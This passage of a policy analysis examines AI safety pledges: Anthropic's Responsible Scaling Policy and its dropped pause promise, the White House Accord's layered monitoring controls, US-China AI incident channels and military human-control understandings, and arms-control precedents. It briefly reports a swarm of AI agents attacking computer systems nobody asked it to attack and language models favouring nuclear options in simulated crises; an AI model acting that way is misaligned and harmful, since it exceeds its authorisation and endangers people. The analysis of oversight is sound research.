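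The chance that anyone would detect a breach, *q* in the audit example, was very low. An outsider who finds no evidence of a security programme can't tell whether the company broke its promise or kept it quietly, and so has no good reason to punish the company.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The group was more international than the one that signed the White House commitments, and included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if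 it could not keep the risk below that level.

Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own only days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul pledge largely described what these three companies had already done.

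The Seoul pledge probably had more influence on companies that did not already have a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not publish a final version until August 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 signed in Seoul, four of the 16 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

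Several frameworks also let developers relax their commitments if competitors lack comparable safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind made its adoption of some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause.

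Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when it suspects a rival of doing so are not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since a similar threat sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the firms in that model respond to an actual breach. A company acting on suspicion might be mistaken, and if it relaxed its safeguards, the others would be entitled to follow.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the looseness of these early commitments. He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Proper research on AI risk could take decades, so he thought it better to try something rough and improve it. He argued that critics should worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether it resolves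 its open questions.

Revising a published safety policy is a sensible way for a company to develop its safety practices, but it makes the policy less useful as a promise. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what the company will do next year, and it can't learn much about that from a document the company expects to rewrite.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became the main test of whether an if-then commitment would hold. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a higher level for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind.

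Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made exceptions much easier to justify. It let the company reduce its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if this happened.

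Anthropic also changed several requirements before they took effect. In March 2025, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It explained that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the dangers that ASL-3 addressed. This may be right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company was correcting a badly designed requirement or relaxing one it was about to miss.

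In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help to persuade governments and rivals to act, but these results gave it only a weak case.

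Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet its policy's later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that nobody can currently achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

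The new policy gives the further reason that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader facing a determined racer has a similar result, although the firm in it cares only about profit. The policy's argument is convenient for a company that earns money by continuing, but it could still be correct.

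Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has argued that the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. According to Williams and Freund, one problem was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Any pledge that relies on self-reporting has this weakness. If the company itself decides whether the condition has been met, stricter requirements give it more reason to decide that it hasn't.

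Critics have focused on what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic said it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause, which makes it difficult to argue that it had never made one.

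Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. In their view, a company that could not put adequate safeguards in place had to pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and perhaps play down the extra risk, or openly drop the promise. They preferred the last option. They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

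They do think Anthropic's new policy loses a credible signal, because a company that stopped work at great expense would have shown that it believed the danger was serious. Anthropic could now publish a report concluding that the risk was unacceptably high and deploy the model anyway, and they doubt this would cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new disclosures.

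Anthropic's disclosures include a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public list of safety goals. The company says it will openly grade itself on these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic also promised to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead in developing a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell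 whether either condition applies. One secretive competitor would be enough to keep the second promise from taking effect.

The company took a similar position on a general pause in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it would support one only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that week that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules.

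In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think the call to slow down was genuine. A company gives up little by making a conditional offer if it expects nobody to meet the condition. Anthropic would have more to lose if rivals accepted, because it would then have to stop or visibly go back on its word.

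### Calls to slow down and the White House Accord

Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress without waiting for such an agreement. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

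Anthropic's chief executive proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

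Musk's version would leave much of what worried Amodei unaddressed, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It would also lengthen the deployment lag that makes secret racing advantageous in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The statements led to an antitrust suit. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under competition law, and Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. A company that voluntarily announces its own slowdown is on safer legal ground than one that negotiates with its competitors, but it has no assurance that they will slow down too.

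On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the accord describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems.
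- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

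The accord is clearer than the 2023 pledges about who should check a company's work, which could make someone inside the company more likely to discover a breach. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The accord also names no penalty. If the auditor reports a serious failure to the board and the board does nothing, the company has broken its commitment, but customers and competitors may never find out.

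Anthropic went further on its own in November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build a successor. It had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

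These steps are costlier than signing an accord. The lost weeks are a sunk cost, which matters because, as Amodei noted, leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is an installment cost that Anthropic could end at any time. Both are some evidence that the company is willing to sacrifice speed, but neither gives it a new reason to keep its promises in the future.

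Anthropic's decision to delay training is stronger evidence the more the company gave up. Better security benefits Anthropic whatever its rivals believe, so part of the delay was an ordinary investment. Its investors didn't seem to mind either, as its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that shareholders always punish a company for slowing down.

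The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that made no progress for six weeks and moved at double speed for the rest of the year would still advance about 1.8 times as far as in a full year at the old pace.

Amodei recommends a rule that every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution the company would accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

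### Pledges that became law

Anthropic credits companies' voluntary frameworks with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All three have begun to require leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund likewise call the company frameworks a foundation for these rules. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei argued for such laws in June 2025 on the grounds that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as their models became more powerful.

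California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This binds the company in a way that a voluntary policy does not, because a court can impose the penalty even if customers and investors don't care about the violation.

A fine of $1 million is very small for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. If a company gained $100 million by breaking its framework, the state would have to prove a hundred separate violations to cancel the gain, and bad publicity would probably deter the company more than the fine. The European Union can fine companies much more, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. Its code of practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply even to companies that refuse to sign the code, and the code gives signatories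 a recognised way to show that they comply.

Making a company liable for breaking its own policy also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. The company says it wants the policy to stay focused on the worst risks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this to mean that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real". On either reading, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the law.

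In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would go further. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, it would require risk assessments, government-approved tests and audits that could block a model's deployment, embedded evaluators, and the 60-to-90-day wait, and would ban training or deploying more capable models until they meet matching safety standards. This ban would restore something like the pause that Anthropic dropped in February, but would apply to every developer the law covers. thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game.

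### Did the pledges change behaviour?

A company that keeps a pledge may have been planning to do the same thing anyway, and Wang and colleagues' scores can't rule this out. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. The two-month head start can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge partly selected companies that were already likely to comply, like the International Monetary Fund treaty that Jana von Stein studied.

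The study also searched for evidence from as far back as the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it did before making the pledge. The only indicator about models' abilities and limits that every company met was reporting what its models can do, which also helps promote them.

Anthropic's experience is better evidence that pledges affect what developers do. The company says its policy led it to develop stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is plausible, since the policy gave the company a specific target and made failure embarrassing. But this is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy.

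Pledges may influence other companies too. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Losing recruits this way would penalize companies for falling behind on safety, without a regulator. But thezvi notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, which would make their stated reasons a less reliable signal of what recruits want.

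The cost of keeping a pledge seems to have strongly affected whether it was kept. Anthropic kept its commitment to the ASL-3 standard, which it met at what it calls reasonable cost. It expected the later standards to be far more expensive, perhaps impossible to meet, and withdrew its commitment to them before they applied. One company's history can't prove a rule, but this is what the models would predict when the gain from breaking a promise grows and the penalty does not.

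However, Anthropic's delay in November came after it had dropped the promise that might have required one. The company may have been responding to new dangers, to its evaluators or to criticism of the earlier change. Researchers could separate these explanations more easily if companies published a report six months after each pledge on what they had done differently because of it, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. He has not tied that promise to a public standard, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether the company has met its goal or lowered it.

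## What governments have promised each other on AI

Since 2023, governments have made promises to each other about AI at summits, in declarations on military AI, and in talks between the United States and China. The main promises set no penalty for a breach and give nobody a right to inspect. They differ in who made them and how precisely they describe what a government should do.

### Summit declarations

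Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to study the risks together and develop policies to address them. They also recognised that national approaches might differ, so a government that did very little could still claim to be following its own approach. Their clearest promise was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

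At that meeting, in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union set the more specific goal of defining the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions, and of preparing proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended but did not sign. Outsiders could check whether the ministers met this goal because it specified what they would produce and by when, and the Paris statement contained no such thresholds. But the ministers had worded it as an aim, so it is hard to say that anyone broke a promise. The companies that accepted the same deadline in Seoul did somewhat better, since several published their safety frameworks in time.

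About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The refusals suggest that governments expect signing such a statement to have consequences. The US government may have feared that critics would later quote the text against it, or it may have wanted AI companies and European regulators to notice the refusal.

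A year later the United States joined China and more than 80 other governments in endorsing a declaration at the New Delhi summit. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could say this without contradicting the declaration, which suggests that it required little of its endorsers.

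### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Support for declarations on military AI has shrunk as the wording has become more specific. At a conference in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number backed a more practical "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on matters such as testing and chains of command, and neither the United States nor China did. Worsening relations between the United States and its allies may also have contributed to the decline.

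The United States has its own declaration, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration calls on states to review the legality of AI weapons, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Inspectors could check most of this, but the declaration doesn't provide for any. Its first version, in February 2023, also called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that clause from the version that other states endorsed in November.

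A year later, in Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to a narrower form of the clause. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the statement. This committed the United States to almost nothing new, because it had already adopted a broader version as policy in 2022. China had been less explicit, so its agreement was probably more informative.

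The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information a leader bases it on. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI used for early warning could distort or invent evidence of an attack, and that some language models have tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning would have kept the Lima promise. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and wants the United States and China to find red lines both can accept.

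### What the change of government in 2025 undid

The change in American AI policy from Biden to Trump illustrates the type shift problem. Biden's main domestic measure on AI safety was an executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Vance's speech in Paris followed within three weeks. The Bletchley Declaration had become a badly outdated guide to American conduct after 15 months, although the United States had not withdrawn from any treaty and the White House had not asked Congress to repeal anything.

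The change also ended the only official talks on AI between the two countries. American and Chinese delegations had met in Geneva in May 2024, with results that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls modest. Washington sent technical experts, but Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

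Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped to run it survived the transition. The report still describes the Lima statement as a concrete understanding between the two countries. The statement may have lasted because keeping it required no staff, budget or meetings. The Geneva channel needed all three, which made it easier to abandon but also more likely to change what either government did.

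### From the May summit to the September summit

Official talks between the US and China resumed after a gap of more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

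On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. He told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The atmosphere was tense because less than two weeks earlier three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless.

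China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials were therefore handling a subject that diplomats and security staff had handled in Geneva. The move to trade officials may help the talks survive, because both governments want the trade consultations to continue, but these officials do not command weapons.

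Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a readout, or written summary, of the results afterwards. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
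|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The Chinese readout also recorded a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

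The difference in terms comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He has said that all US documents will use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the US government now uses "SI" for AI of every kind. A promise about SI should therefore cover the targeting software that armies already have. A government that didn't want to keep such a promise could still claim that it had meant only the more advanced systems.

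The leaders also emphasized different things. Xi called for human control over AI and joint work against its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology while it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States had rejected global governance of AI altogether in New Delhi.

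### The November understanding

In a speech on 10 November about plans for the dialogue, Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said only that they "expect" to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes both remarks. The exchange of testing practices was an American forecast, and neither September readout mentions it.

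Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to the Chinese readout in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The readout does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or the testing of models. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a marked change from his position in September. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) points out that he did not say what they would contain or when they would apply.

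Bessent disclosed the understanding on military AI in an interview with CNBC that day, and he worded it in three ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate the first version. It might not violate the second, if one strike is not a major action, and it would probably satisfy the third if an officer had ordered the operation.

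China has publicly endorsed human control of AI in general, but the only source for the more specific military promise is the US Treasury secretary. He has given three versions of it, and observers cannot tell which one Xi accepted, or whether Xi would consider any of them accurate.

### The case for promises without enforcement

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are best judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such measures do not limit anyone's weapons. They can work without penalties because they are meant to prevent a war that neither side wants. A promise to answer the telephone in a crisis is close to what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because a government that fears an accidental war will want to answer.

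The Cold War provides encouraging examples. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on measures to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, and in 1987 they set up centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. These arrangements proved adaptable. The United States and Russia extended the centres' work to computer attacks in 2013, and in 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

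An AI incident channel would be most useful when one country's system harmed the other by accident. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network. If Washington called it an accident only after China had traced the attack, Beijing would learn little, since a deliberate attacker would say the same. But a deliberate attacker would rarely report an attack that its victim had not yet noticed, so an early alert can be believable even though sending it takes almost no effort. This is a good reason to set up the channel before anyone needs it.

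Neither government can give early warning of an incident that its own companies have hidden from it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm.

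Such channels between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases China refused to talk as a form of protest, and an AI accident that killed people might provoke the same response.

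War on the Rocks concedes that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. Russia, for example, stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document, in 2023. But War on the Rocks adds that a departure from expected behaviour can itself be an early warning. This works only if the parties have agreed on what to expect.

### The case that they are too vague to break

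Chatham House is more pessimistic about the whole field. It argues that most international efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, because rival powers cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities and governments seeking growth do not want regulation. On this view, better-drafted summit texts will not help much, and governments may accept binding rules only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl.

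The November understanding is especially open to this criticism, because an army that kept to a strict version of it would give up speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces hope to use AI to decide and act faster than their opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Each side would gain by letting its systems act while the other waited for human approval, so the promise looks more like one made in a prisoner's dilemma than an agreement to answer the telephone.

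Vague wording also lets each government treat its existing practice as compliance. A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. The United States could say that it already complies with the understanding without changing anything, and China could say the same about its own rules. If China later saw a swarm of American drones choosing targets, it might call this a breach while the United States sincerely denied it. The promise would then have added a dispute about good faith to the one that caused the fighting.

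The two cases mostly concern different promises. The argument for confidence-building measures is strong for the incident channel, which both governments would have reason to use. It is much weaker for the military understanding, though that could become useful if they defined its terms.

### What an observer could check

For most of these promises, outside observers can look for evidence that governments have complied, but that evidence is easiest to find for the promises with the least at stake.

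| Promise | Evidence of compliance | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue in November 2026 | Both governments confirm that the exchange took place | November ends without an exchange that both recognise |
| Incident channel | Named contacts, an agreed threshold, regular test messages | A government conceals a serious incident, or leaves an alert unanswered |
| Human control over nuclear use | Published rules requiring a person to authorise any launch | A system that can launch without a human order |
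| Human involvement in military decisions | Published definitions of "major" and "involved" | A major attack that no person approved |
| Exchange of testing practices | Both governments describe what they exchanged | None, since neither has promised it |

Even whether the first promise in the table has been kept can be disputed. The Korea Times thought the promised exchange probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case a few sentences about AI between Trump and Xi might count as keeping the promise. A breach of the promises in the third and fourth rows would be obvious to anyone who saw it, but those promises concern some of the most secret systems either country has. A log showing that an officer pressed a button would not prove that the officer had time to think, and verifying military AI by technical means would require far more access than either government has offered.

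Each government could make its own promise easier to check without waiting for the other. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Creating the command would not break the November understanding, since people can approve what autonomous weapons do. If the Pentagon published the command's rules on who must approve an attack and how long they have to decide, Beijing would have its first real evidence of how Washington interprets its promise.

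## What arms control shows about pledges and inspections

Governments have made each other far more promises about weapons than about AI so far, and some of those promises included inspections and penalties. Five cases from the past century combined pledges, inspections and penalties in different ways, with very different results.

### Warships in plain sight

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The Americans opened by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 big warships, built or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The final terms came close to this. Scrapping was a much stronger commitment than a speech, since a country that changed its mind would need years to replace a battleship.

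The treaty provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that the parties could do without them because shipyards built these huge warships in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss a slightly overweight ship but thought a small excess would hardly matter.

Several navies cheated a little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that two American carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, though the United States claimed the extra tonnage under a clause on defences against air and submarine attack. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each a fifth heavier than announced. The paper also lists the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed.

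The bigger problem was that navies could legally keep building cruisers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so all five navies built cruisers up to the cap. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this competition, and the three largest navies agreed on cruiser limits only in 1930. Japan left the system at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman still credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for over a decade.

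### Germ weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the leak until 1992.

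Foreign spies could monitor battleship construction but not germ weapons work, because a laboratory making a weapon looks much like one making a vaccine. A right to inspect helps only if countries use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no member has ever done so.

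The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much closer checking in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each posted inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The later START treaties extended inspections to long-range weapons. New START, the last of them, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and together they made 328 before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

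None of this stopped either side from leaving. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Russia suspended New START's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. New START expired in February 2026.

Failed inspection, however, is at most a partial explanation of the INF case. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and American intelligence officials date the start of work on the banned missile to the mid-2000s. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors might have missed it because they watched only certain sites. The five-year gap between the accusation and the withdrawal fits a complaint from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, that Washington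 is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

### Why openness can be dangerous

Governments rarely accept inspections, even though inspections cost little compared with weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that the military risk deters governments, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also see how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Suppose a secret effort succeeds in any given period with probability λ. If it fails, the rival notices it with probability τ. The deal ends in either case, because a successful effort soon becomes obvious. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the first state keeps its word if

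[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

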